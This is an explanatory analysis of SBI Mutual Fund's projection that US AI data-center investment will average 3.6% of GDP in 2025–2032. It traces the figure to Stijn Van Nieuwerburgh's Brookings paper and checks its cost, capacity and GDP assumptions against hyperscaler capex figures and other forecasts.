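# SBI Mutual Fund's Estimate That AI Investment Will Average 3.6% of US GDP

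## What did SBI Mutual Fund say, and where does its 3.6% come from?

In November 2026, the Indian fund manager SBI Mutual Fund projected that US investment in artificial intelligence would average about 3.6% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year between 2025 and 2032. GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year. The fund compared this figure with the dotcom cycle of 2000, at 1.1% of GDP, and the railroad boom of the 19th century, at 2.2%.

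The projection became public on 9 November through a news agency story, IANS's *India likely to benefit from slowdown in AI investment cycle* (2026). The fund also warned that if AI revenues came into doubt, "sustaining capex at current financing costs could come under question", and the damage would spread to related industries, US shares and US growth. Capex is short for capital expenditure, the money that companies put into long-lived assets. The fund's reasoning is roughly that technology companies are borrowing heavily to build, and that this borrowing pushes up long-term bond yields, the annual return that investors demand for lending for ten years or more. Each new loan therefore costs more than the last. Companies can accept that cost as long as they and their lenders expect AI to earn it back. In the passages IANS reported, the fund described what would happen if people began to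 doubt AI revenue, but it did not predict that revenue would disappoint.

The fund very probably did not calculate the percentages itself. After rounding, all three match figures in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper that the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) had drafted for a September conference of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington.

### What the percentages measure

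Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last more than a year, such as buildings, power equipment and chips. It includes the cost of a new data center but not running costs such as electricity and technicians' wages.

A share of 3.6% means that for every $100 of goods and services the United States produces in a year, companies spend $3.60 on AI data centers and the equipment inside them. Economists like this measure for comparing distant periods because raw dollar amounts don't account for how much prices and the economy have grown since, for example, railroad companies were building in 1880. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the projected eight-year total at $10.3 trillion in today's money, or about $1.3 trillion a year.

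Most of that money goes to computers. He puts the cost of a typical AI campus that draws 200 megawatts (MW) of power at about $8.2 billion. Running continuously, it would use as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households. The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, the data center facility $2.2 billion and the additional power infrastructure $0.4 billion. The largest equipment cost is racks of GPUs, the specialized chips that train and run AI models, at around $4 million a rack. One of these racks can draw well over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a rack in a traditional data center, and increasingly needs liquid cooling piped directly to the chips. Many older data centers can't supply that much power or remove that much heat without extensive rebuilding, so companies are building new ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divides the costs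 a little differently and finds that the three largest are servers, the facility and networking equipment.

A few hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center companies, drive the spending. Here the term covers Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Together they spent about $97 billion on capex in 2020. By 2025 the yearly figure was over $400 billion, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects more than $800 billion in 2026. These totals include everything the five companies build, in any country, so dividing them by US GDP won't necessarily give his percentage. The 2026 total would for the first time exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before they pay for new investment. A company in that position has to raise outside money or draw on its savings, so the financing costs in the fund's warning start to matter.

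The 3.6% measures the size of AI investment relative to US GDP, not how much AI adds to economic growth. AI spending's contribution to growth depends on how much the spending has changed since the year before. The two are easy to confuse, especially because the fund also credited AI capex with supporting strong US growth.

In an economy that produced $100 last year, an increase in data center spending from $2 to $3.60 this year adds as much as 1.6 percentage points to growth. If spending was already $3.60 last year, it adds nothing, and if it fell from $5, it subtracts 1.4 points. This year's spending is roughly 3.6% of GDP in all three cases. Imports further weaken the link between spending's share of GDP and growth. A server that an American company buys from a factory in Taiwan counts in full as capex, but statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. So the United States could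 hold AI investment at 3.6% of GDP for years and get little direct growth from it after reaching that level.

### The fund and its monthly commentary

SBI Funds Management, a subsidiary of State Bank of India (SBI), runs SBI Mutual Fund, pooling savers' money and investing it for them. According to Business Today's *Beyond mutual funds* (2026), the company is separately listed on the stock market and dominant in Indian mutual funds, and brokerages also point to its growing business in managed portfolios and alternative funds.

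The bank also has an economics team, SBI Research, which publishes a bulletin called Ecowrap. Headline writers tend to shorten both SBI Research and SBI Mutual Fund to "SBI", so the two are easy to mix up. Three weeks after the AI story, Business Today's *RBI could raise repo rate by 50 bps in December* (2026) reported that "SBI" had raised its forecast for India's growth in the current fiscal year from 7.3% to 7.7%. That forecast came from the bank's economists, while the AI projection came from the fund manager, which decides where to invest and explains those decisions to its customers.

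SBI Mutual Fund gave the AI figures in its regular market commentary for October 2026. IANS reported that the main Indian share indices gained about 2 to 3% that month, while an index of emerging markets fell 6.6%. South Korea, whose market had risen earlier in the year on enthusiasm for AI, lost 16.2%. The fund used the projection to help explain these moves. It argued that AI had "sucked in capital from most other assets", so any weakening there would send money elsewhere, possibly to India. The company sells Indian funds, so its argument needs checking, but its interest in the conclusion is hardly a reason to dismiss it.

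It is unclear who wrote the commentary, because IANS named no author. Free Press Journal reported at the time that Rajeev Radhakrishnan, the fund's chief investment officer for fixed income, and Gaurav Mehta, who ran one of its equity teams, wrote the fund's November 2025 review. They may have written this one too. But Lokmat Times' *Equity investment environment remains cautious amid uncertainty, rising crude prices* (2026) attributed the views in the fund's April 2026 review only to SBI Funds Management.

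IANS gave no source for the three percentages either. It would be unfair to blame the fund for this, because it credits other people's data elsewhere. In a monthly presentation from May, SBI Mutual Fund (2026) credited a chart to Bloomberg, the US Energy Information Administration, the French asset manager Amundi and its own research team. The October commentary may well have included a similar credit that a reporter cut to shorten the story.

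### The match with the Brookings paper

Van Nieuwerburgh's headline estimate is 3.63% of GDP a year. His figures for the older booms are 2.24% for railroads and 1.10% for telecom and fiber, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

| Investment boom | SBI Mutual Fund, as reported by IANS | Van Nieuwerburgh's Brookings paper |
|---|---|---|
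| AI | about 3.6% of GDP, 2025–2032 | 3.63%, 2025–2032 |
| Railroads | 2.2%, 19th century | 2.24%, 1870–1890 |
| Dotcom or telecom | 1.1%, "dotcom cycle in 2000" | 1.10%, telecom and fiber, 1996–2003 |

Three matching numbers, with the same eight-year forecast period and nearly the same historical comparisons, are very hard to explain as coincidence. Anyone estimating these shares independently would have to decide when the railroad boom began and ended, what to count as railroad investment, how many of the planned data centers companies will finish, and what each will cost. A different answer to any of these questions would change the result.

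Van Nieuwerburgh's own estimate of AI investment has changed by most of a percentage point. Columbia Business School gave it as roughly 2.8% of GDP in an earlier article about his research. He had a draft of the paper, also titled *Financing the AI Buildout*, by 20 March 2026, and the estimate was 3.63% by the 4 September version. Given a change that large, a second forecaster working alone would be unlikely to arrive at the same figure to one decimal place. The change also helps to date the fund's source, since its 3.6% matches the September estimate rather than the earlier one.

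The 3.6% figure was public more than six weeks before the IANS story. The Brookings conference took place on 24 and 25 September, and on the first day the journalist Courtenay Brown (2026) reported both the $10.3 trillion and the 3.6% in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, for the news site Axios. The percentage is also in the one-line summary on the paper's web page, Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout*. The fund's staff could have read the paper, a news story or a bank's research note that quoted either.

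The fund and Van Nieuwerburgh could conceivably both have taken their railroad and telecom figures from a third source, since economic historians have studied both booms for decades. That is much less likely for the AI figure, which Van Nieuwerburgh presents as his own estimate.

Only the last row of the table shows a real discrepancy. IANS attached the number to the year 2000 and to "dotcom", which suggests websites and technology shares, while Van Nieuwerburgh's 1.10% covers telecom networks and fiber over eight years. Somebody between the paper and the wire story seems to have replaced a technical label with a familiar one. If anything, this strengthens the case that the number was borrowed, because an analyst measuring dotcom investment from scratch would probably have included the computers and software that companies bought in those years, and would then have been unlikely to get 1.1%.

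Journalists do not appear to have made the connection. EconoTimes came closest in a 12 November article that covered the Brookings figures and, in its final paragraph, reported the fund's warning about AI revenue, citing the Indian business channel NDTV Profit. But it treated the two as separate news.

The 3.6% figures from Brookings and SBI Mutual Fund are very likely the same estimate, so the fund's use of it shows only that professional investors found it credible enough to repeat, not that a second team reached it independently. The fund added a judgement about markets, which is that the spending depends on confidence in AI revenue and that a loss of confidence would spread.

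The IANS story also omits an important condition. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that a buildout of a certain size "would require" investment averaging roughly 3.6% of GDP. He measures that size in gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity, each equal to 1,000 MW. In his central case, companies complete 183 GW in the United States by 2032 and are by then already spending on another 118 GW, to be completed later. The IANS story doesn't mention the gigawatts and states that AI capex "is projected to average" 3.6%.

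The figure is also mostly a forecast. When the fund published it, only the first of the eight years, 2025, had ended, and 2026 had less than two months to run. The other six years were still to come. The railroad and telecom percentages it is compared with are rough, but they describe booms that ended long ago. Companies could still cancel AI projects, run short of electricity or find that chips have become cheaper, and any of these would lower the 3.6%.

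## How is the 3.6% calculated?

Van Nieuwerburgh multiplies the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity by the number of gigawatts he expects companies to build, then divides the total by eight years of forecast US GDP. Most of the uncertainty comes from the construction forecast and the chips, and the GDP forecast matters fairly little.

### The cost of one campus

The calculation starts with the $8.2 billion campus. Its building costs $2.2 billion, or about $11 million per megawatt, and the $0.4 billion for power covers substations, high-voltage lines and the connection to the grid.

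That leaves $5.6 billion for IT equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Data Centers* (2026), the slides for a lecture he gave in March, contains a simple version of the calculation. AI computing takes up 70% of the 200 MW, and its equipment costs $40 million per megawatt. About 70% of the money goes on GPU servers and 15% on the network that links them. The rest goes on storage, ordinary processors and assembly.

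By September, he was basing his cost estimate on the number of racks. Cooling and other building systems use some of the campus's 200 MW. He assumes the campus draws 1.2 watts for every watt its computers use, which leaves about 167 MW for computing. A rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs needs roughly 142 kilowatts, so the campus has room for about 1,170 racks, or 84,000 GPUs. At $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and the remaining $0.9 billion covers the rest of the IT system.

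Both methods give $5.6 billion. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though he already knew the March answer when he did the second calculation. Dividing $8.2 billion by 0.2 GW gives $41 billion per gigawatt, which the rest of the estimate depends on.

### From announced projects to $10.3 trillion

Developers have announced far more American data centers than Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to build. The projects in his model total about 527 GW. According to figures EconoTimes took from the paper, companies in his model finish 182.8 GW (35%) between 2025 and 2032, finish 117.2 GW (22%) after 2032, and never complete the other 226.9 GW (43%). The September draft has a slightly different figure, 118 GW, for the projects finished after 2032.

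The 183 GW would be equivalent to 915 of the 200 MW campuses. *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* (Schneider, 2026), a Reuters report, describes 183 GW as a conservative estimate and puts current installed capacity at about 57 GW. The estimate is conservative compared with the 527 GW that developers have announced, but it still looks ambitious because companies would have to add about 23 GW a year, or two-fifths of the country's current capacity.

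At $41 billion each, 183 GW cost $7.5 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's total is $10.3 trillion, so $2.8 trillion still needs explaining.

The 3.6% partly reflects rising costs. Van Nieuwerburgh put the cost of a campus at $41 billion per gigawatt in 2025 and had it rising by 4% a year, which brings it to about $54 billion by 2032. He explained this in October to Aaron Klein, a senior fellow at Brookings, who had noticed that the cost seemed to stay the same throughout the period. They were discussing the paper for the podcast episode that accompanies Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). The journalist Xu Chao published a Chinese transcript in *史上最大投资潮*.

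How much this adds depends on when companies build. If they finish the same capacity every year, the average gigawatt costs about $47 billion and the 183 GW cost $8.6 trillion. If they finish more each year than the last, more of the capacity is built at the higher prices, and the total is closer to $9 trillion.

Companies spend the other $1.3 trillion to $1.7 trillion by 2032 on data centers that open later. A developer has to buy land, put up a building and pay for a substation well before installing the first rack. Building all 118 GW of these later projects would cost about $6.4 trillion at 2032 prices, so this spending would cover between a fifth and just over a quarter of the work. That seems reasonable, because buildings and power come first and make up about a third of a campus's cost.

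### Dividing by GDP

The last step uses nominal GDP, which is measured at current prices and so grows with inflation as well as output. US nominal GDP was about $30.8 trillion in 2025. If it grows by 4% a year, it will total $284 trillion over the eight years from 2025 to 2032, and $10.3 trillion is 3.63% of that.

If GDP grows 5% a year, it totals $294 trillion over the eight years and the share falls to 3.5%. Van Nieuwerburgh gave the same answer for that case, which he described as 3% inflation plus 2% real growth. His headline figure is therefore based on slower growth, evidently about 4%. Brown reported that $3.7 trillion in 2032 would be roughly 9% of GDP, which puts GDP that year at about $41 trillion. This also fits growth of 4% a year, which would bring GDP to $40.5 trillion.

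He also considered a case in which AI raises productivity enough for real growth to reach 4% a year. In Xu's account of the interview, he put the share in that case at about 3%. This looks a little low, because with 3% inflation, nominal growth would be 7% and the share would be 3.3%. For the share to fall to 3.0%, nominal growth would have to exceed 9% a year. He may have been rounding, and he is still right that a percentage point of growth either way doesn't change the estimate much.

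Because costs and GDP both rise by 4% a year, a gigawatt costs about 0.13% of that year's GDP whether a company builds it in 2026 or 2032. Adding 10 GW to the forecast or removing it therefore changes the eight-year average by about 0.17 percentage points. Companies spent well under 3.6% of GDP in 2025, so they would have to spend well over 3.6% in later years to reach that average.

### Why the March draft had 2.8%

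The March draft used a simpler calculation. Van Nieuwerburgh took 200 GW of new capacity at a constant $41 billion per GW, which comes to $8.2 trillion. He spread this over eight years, with nominal GDP growing by 5% a year, and got an average of 2.8% of GDP.

Between March and September, he lowered the capacity he assumed companies would finish by 2032, yet the total rose by $2.1 trillion. The table shows where the increase came from by changing one assumption at a time.

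| Change, applied in order | Eight-year total | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| March draft: 200 GW at $41 billion, GDP growing 5% a year | $8.2 trillion | 2.8% |
| GDP grows 4% a year | $8.2 trillion | 2.9% |
| Companies finish 183 GW by 2032 | $7.5 trillion | 2.6% |
| Costs rise 4% a year | $8.6 trillion | 3.0% |
| Early spending on later projects counts too | $10.3 trillion | 3.6% |

The last two rows assume that companies finish the same amount of capacity every year. If they finish more in the later years, rising costs explain more of the increase and early spending explains less.

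The estimate rose by almost a third in six months, from 2.8% to 3.6%, mostly because Van Nieuwerburgh changed what he counted and how he priced it, not because the AI boom grew. The cost of a campus in 2025 was $8.2 billion in both versions.

He reached the two capacity figures, 200 GW in March and 183 GW in September, in very different ways. The March figure is the total of a list of planned projects, with no deduction for cancellations, although he wrote that capacity could grow by "as much as" that amount. His March slides show another 36 GW already under construction, which he seems to have left out of the $8.2 trillion. Including it would have raised the March estimate to about 3.3%. In September he started with a much larger pipeline and assumed that only about a third of it would be ready by 2032.

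The September method is better. It was unrealistic to count every planned data center as finished and to leave out money spent on unfinished sites. But the new method requires forecasting how many projects will fail, which is hard.

### Testing the estimate

The next table changes one part of the September calculation at a time and keeps the rest the same. Every row except the last assumes that companies build at an even pace.

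| Change | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| Companies never start the projects due after 2032 | 3.0% |
| 50 GW of the 183 GW slips past 2032 | 3.0% |
| A quarter of the capacity uses IT equipment at half the price | 3.3% |
| Cost per gigawatt stays at $41 billion | 3.2% |
| Cost per gigawatt rises 8% a year | 4.2% |
| IT equipment costs 20% less | 3.1% |
| IT equipment costs 20% more | 4.1% |
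| Companies replace chips after five years, and the total leaves this out | 4.0% to 4.5% |

None of these changes is extreme, and several could happen together. A reasonable range is therefore about 3% to 4.5%, and the second decimal place in 3.63% means very little. Even 3% would be more than $1 trillion of investment a year.

### How much will companies finish?

EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) described another estimate, based on an analysis of thousands of planned facilities, but didn't name who made it. The 35% matches the share of announced projects that Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to finish by 2032, which seems to support his forecast.

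It may not be. He expects companies to finish 57% of the pipeline eventually, but only 35% by 2032. If they never build more than 35%, the later projects and most of the early spending on them drop out of the calculation, and the average falls to about 3%. The unnamed analysis may also be his own, in which case the match is not evidence.

Nobody knows exactly how large the pipeline is either. In Texas, developers have asked to connect data centers that would need more than five times the state's existing electricity supply. Some developers apply at several sites before deciding where to build a single project, so the requests count that project more than once. When the developer picks a site, the other applications lapse, even though no data center has been cancelled. A low completion rate partly corrects for this double counting.

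Other proposals are real but still lack a power source, permits or customers. Electricity is probably the hardest of these to secure. By Van Nieuwerburgh's conversion, 915 campuses running continuously would use as much power as 156 million average households, more than the United States has. His March slides put the average wait for a grid connection at four years, so a campus that needs the grid and is due to open in 2032 has to join the queue by about 2028. Some developers are avoiding the wait by building their own power plants.

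Data center projects are already running late. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that up to half of the capacity planned for that year could be delayed. EconoTimes cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that about half of the capacity planned for the next few years will be ready on time.

Short delays hardly affect the 3.6%. A campus due in 2027 that opens in 2028 still falls within the eight years and costs about the same share of GDP. Delays matter when they push a project past 2032, because the racks, which account for most of the money, go in last. Because grid connections take four years, such delays are quite likely for projects planned for 2031 and 2032.

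Abandoned projects raise total spending slightly, because developers often spend money on a site before they give up on it. Judging by his abstract, Van Nieuwerburgh's total leaves out the 227 GW that companies never complete. If developers spent 1% of the full cost of those projects before abandoning them, this would add about $0.1 trillion, much too little to make up for a serious shortfall in construction.

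### Will chips get cheaper?

IT equipment accounts for $28 billion of the $41 billion cost per gigawatt, so chip prices affect the total more than construction costs do. If each $4 million rack cost $1 million more, a gigawatt would cost about $47 billion.

In the interview, Klein asked why the cost of a data center would keep rising when computing has become cheaper for decades. Van Nieuwerburgh answered that he measures data centers by the power they draw, not the calculations they perform. Suppose a new rack does twice as much computing as an old one on the same electricity and costs 10% more. Each calculation is much cheaper, but filling a 200 MW campus with racks costs more.

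Cheaper computing could still lower the total if companies needed fewer data centers. Van Nieuwerburgh doubts they will, because he expects lower prices to increase demand as developers train larger models and people find more uses for them. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Van Nieuwerburgh's March slides include the industry view that the list of uses for AI is "12 miles long and growing".

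This is plausible, and it has been true of computing so far. But the Jevons paradox holds in some markets and not in others. Demand has to grow at least as fast as efficiency to keep the number of gigawatts from falling, and customers have to pay enough for the extra use to justify the building. Van Nieuwerburgh's capacity forecast comes from developers' plans, which already include guesses about demand. If those guesses are too high, the estimate will be too high even if the price per gigawatt is correct.

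The $41 billion may also be too high for some of the buildings. It is the cost of a campus for training AI models, but the forecast appears to cover all kinds of new data centers. Some will run ordinary websites and business software on cheaper equipment. The March calculation partly accounted for this by assigning only 70% of the power to AI hardware, but in September Van Nieuwerburgh assumed that GPU racks would fill all the available space.

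Other forecasters' totals vary too much to settle the matter. Goldman Sachs notes that market commentators often quote $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over the next five years, or $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh's $1.3 trillion a year falls within that range, but almost any serious estimate would. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* uses a cost of $6.6 trillion, based on the low end of a range attributed to "Huang", presumably Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Forecasts like these can cover different years and countries, so similar totals are weak evidence that two forecasters agree.

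### Are replacement chips included?

A data center's building can last for decades, much longer than its chips. Van Nieuwerburgh's March slides list a useful life of four to six years for GPUs, compared with 30 to 35 for the equipment that converts power. Chips installed in 2025 would need replacing around 2030, while the buildout is still going on.

The $41 billion per gigawatt pays for one set of chips. The $10.3 trillion total probably excludes replacements, because new capacity, rising costs and a reasonable amount of early spending already account for all of it. His abstract doesn't mention replacements either. He may have included some, with companies spending less on later projects than the arithmetic suggests.

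If the estimate leaves out replacement chips, it omits a large cost. If companies build at an even pace and replace their chips after five years, by 2032 they would have replaced the chips they installed from 2025 through 2027, at a cost of about $2.4 trillion. If they start slowly and build more each year, they would have fewer old chips to replace, and the cost would be about $1.1 trillion. Both figures cover only the new data centers, not the 57 GW that the country already has.

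Companies might keep their chips for longer. A GPU still works after five years, and the hyperscalers have lengthened the period over which they spread the cost of equipment in their accounts. That change raises the profits they report each year, so it is weak evidence of how long they will use the chips. If they use the chips for six years, replacements by 2032 would cost between $0.6 trillion and $1.7 trillion.

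The shortage of electricity could have the opposite effect. A company that can't get a larger grid connection can still do more computing by replacing old racks with more efficient ones. So the shortage could stop companies from finishing 183 GW, but it might also make them replace chips sooner in the data centers they do finish.

After 2032, replacing chips would become the main expense. If chips last five years, keeping 183 GW supplied means replacing about 37 GW every year. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, that would cost about 3.3% of GDP a year, nearly as much as the buildout, without adding any new data centers.

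## How does actual spending compare with the projection?

The five hyperscalers spent well under 3.6% of US GDP in 2025 and will do so again in 2026, but analysts expect them to reach about that level in 2027. For the eight-year average to reach 3.63%, spending would then have to stay above 4% of GDP until 2032, which is more than most analysts have forecast.

The five companies spent $97 billion in 2020, about 0.5% of US GDP. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives more recent totals from Visible Alpha, an S&P Global service that collects analysts' forecasts: $404 billion for 2025, $790 billion for 2026 and $1.2 trillion for 2027. If GDP grows by 4% a year, these totals equal 1.3%, 2.5% and 3.6% of GDP. Gerut didn't say which companies the totals cover, but the first two totals are close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for the five hyperscalers.

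### Spending in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second quarter and 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table shows each company's spending and its guidance (its own forecast for the year).

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
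|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Most of the increase in guidance came before August. In February, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) put the four companies' plans at around $650 billion, up from $359 billion in 2025. That month, Fortune (2026) quoted the investment firm Apollo's calculation that hyperscalers would spend about 2% of GDP in 2026. By July, the four companies' guidance had reached $720–745 billion, and in October the top of that range fell slightly.

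To meet the October guidance, the four companies have to spend $205–225 billion in the last quarter, about as much as in the third. That looks achievable for the group, but Alphabet and Meta have a lot left to spend. Alphabet needs to spend $63–73 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Meta needs to spend $49–59 billion. Amazon spent so much in the third quarter that it could spend less in the fourth. If Alphabet or Meta falls short, some of the spending will probably move into 2027, which would hardly affect an eight-year average.

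Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its figures cover different periods from the others'. Its capex from June to August was $28.5 billion, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). Holloway (2026) reported in *Oracle Q1 Results* that its guidance for the year to May 2027 is $90–95 billion. Adding that to the other four companies' guidance gives $810–835 billion, in line with Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of more than $800 billion for 2026. At the pace of their latest quarters, the five are already spending about $950 billion a year, or 3% of GDP.

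Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly", but neither has given a figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them.

### What the average requires

Eight years at 3.63% add up to 29 percentage points of GDP. If the five companies' totals are a fair guide to the whole sector, 2025 and 2026 together account for 3.8 of those points. To match the projection, spending in the other six years would have to total about 25 points, or 4.2% of GDP a year. In dollars, that is $9.1 trillion of the projected $10.3 trillion, an average of just over $1.5 trillion a year.

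The next table shows what different levels of spending after 2026 would do to the average.

| Yearly spending, 2027–2032 | Eight-year average |
|---|---|
| Stays at 2.5% of GDP, as in 2026 | 2.4% |
| 3.0% of GDP | 2.7% |
| 3.6% of GDP | 3.2% |
| 4.2% of GDP | 3.6% |

The growth needed to reach 3.63% doesn't look extreme. If the companies spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, they would need to increase spending by only about 9% a year after that to spend a total of $10.3 trillion by 2032. That is well below the growth in Visible Alpha's figures, which is 96% in 2026 and 52% in 2027. But the 9% growth would have to continue for five years without a serious downturn, starting from a level twelve times that of 2020.

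Analysts have generally expected less than this. In August, Apollo's chief economist reported in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) that the consensus forecast was for hyperscaler capex of roughly 3% of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029. If that forecast is right and other companies add little to the total, the sector would have to spend about 5.4% of GDP a year from 2030 to 2032 to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's average.

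The August consensus is already out of date. Slok's figure for 2027 was 3.1% of GDP, or about $1 trillion, and by October Visible Alpha's was $1.2 trillion. Analysts have been raising these forecasts all year, so their numbers for 2029 deserve little weight. Still, anyone who relies on the 3.6% estimate is assuming that analysts will have to raise their forecasts much further.

### How much of this is American AI investment?

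Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate covers data centers in the United States, whoever builds them. The five companies' worldwide totals are too high for comparison because they include spending in other countries, and too low because they leave out other companies' spending on US data centers.

They are too high partly because the companies buy things that have little to do with AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, gives Amazon as an example. Amazon is consistently the largest spender, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, and a considerable share of its capex goes on warehouses and deliveries. In the third quarter of 2026, its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion in capex. At that rate, the rest of Amazon would spend about $110 billion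 a year, or 0.3% of US GDP.

Two estimates put the AI part of hyperscaler spending in 2026 at about $560 billion, or 1.7% of GDP. ainauten's *The data center era that's reshaping America*, a summary of an Axios article from August, put the five hyperscalers' capital spending at more than $750 billion and the AI share at roughly three quarters. William Gildea and Azeem Azhar, who write for the newsletter Exponential View, estimated AI capital spending at $560 billion, according to a summary by Edward Conard (2026). The estimates may share a source, so I would give their close agreement little weight.

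The companies also build abroad. Oracle's chief executive told analysts that its sites are spread across the United States and the world, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*. If a fifth of the five companies' AI spending goes to other countries, which is only a guess, about $450 billion remains in the United States in 2026, or 1.4% of GDP instead of 2.5%.

But the totals leave out developers, power companies and smaller AI cloud firms such as CoreWeave. Soto and colleagues warn that the totals could increasingly understate AI investment as hyperscalers lease more data centers built by others. Meta, for example, owns 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion. Its partners are responsible for the other 80%, about $33 billion, and Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion of leases that had not yet started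 and other obligations. In its latest quarter, Oracle signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts that need no extra capital from Oracle, in some cases because the customer brings its own hardware.

Adding the developers' spending to the hyperscalers' would count some buildings twice. Microsoft's capex was low in the third quarter partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, which suggests that Microsoft records some leased data centers as capex when it receives them.

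These errors cancel out only if everyone other than the five hyperscalers spends about $350 billion on American AI data centers in 2026, or 44% of an $800 billion total. That share seems high, because outside investors mostly pay for buildings and power, which make up only about a third of a campus's cost. The true figure for 2026 is probably somewhat below 2.5% of GDP.

This hardly changes the average required in the remaining years. Even if the sector spent only 0.7% of GDP in 2025 and 1.4% in 2026, it would need to average 4.5% a year from 2027 instead of 4.2%. But spending would have to rise much more to reach that average, more than tripling from its 2026 share of GDP.

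Official statistics avoid the problem of foreign spending but have others. The Census Bureau tracks data center construction in the United States, which covers the buildings but not the computers inside. The national accounts cover computers but also include ordinary office machines. Soto and colleagues describe estimating AI spending by extending the trend from before 2023 and counting any spending above it as AI. This method becomes less reliable each year because other changes also push spending away from the old trend.

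### Other forecasts

Most rival forecasts cover a group of companies, not a country, so they can't be used to test the 3.6% directly. In September, Goldman Sachs strategists expected the five largest US hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, above a consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). In November, the investment bank Jefferies put the 2027 consensus for the four companies other than Oracle at $1.04 trillion, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).

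Larger forecasts tend to include more companies. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* covers a projection by the research firm TrendForce for nine companies, four of them Chinese. Morgan Stanley's figure of about $1.6 trillion is for eight companies, although the headline of Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026) mentions only four.

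| Forecaster | Spending in 2027 | What it counts | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus, from Jefferies | $1.04 trillion | Worldwide capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | 3.1% |
| Goldman Sachs | $1.2 trillion | Worldwide capex of the five largest US hyperscalers | 3.6% |
| TrendForce | over $1.5 trillion | Worldwide capex of five US and four Chinese cloud companies | over 4.5% |
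| Morgan Stanley | about $1.6 trillion | AI infrastructure spending by eight companies | 4.8% |

The last column shows only the size of each forecast. Chinese companies' data centers in China obviously add nothing to American investment.

Longer forecasts are harder to compare. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh cited a 2025 estimate by Morgan Stanley that hyperscalers' computing needs would require roughly $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028. That is about $0.7 trillion a year, a little over half of the $1.3 trillion a year he now expects in the United States alone. The estimate also looks low today because, on Visible Alpha's figures, companies will have spent $2.4 trillion by the end of 2027, though perhaps a quarter of that isn't for AI.

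In the same draft, he called his US estimate "broadly consistent" with global projections from Morgan Stanley, the consulting firm McKinsey and others. This supports his estimate less than it seems to, because a global forecast should be larger than a US one for the same years and assets. If the two totals are similar, the global forecaster expects less US investment than he does.

Christopher Wood, a strategist at Jefferies, is more pessimistic than any of these forecasters and thinks the capex race could peak in 2026, or at least pause. Jefferies cites lenders' growing caution. If spending then stayed at its 2026 share of GDP, the eight-year average would be about 2.4%.

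### What could slow construction?

Companies can spend this much only if they have somewhere to put the equipment. Oracle delivered 850 MW of AI capacity to customers from June to August, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. For the United States to add 23 GW a year, as Van Nieuwerburgh projects, companies would together have to deliver almost seven times Oracle's 850 MW every quarter.

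Oracle's 850 MW of capacity contained more than 300,000 GPUs, compared with about 357,000 in Van Nieuwerburgh's model of a campus. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking, close to the 68% that he assigns to IT equipment. His estimate of what a gigawatt contains therefore looks reasonable, but the number of gigawatts is more uncertain.

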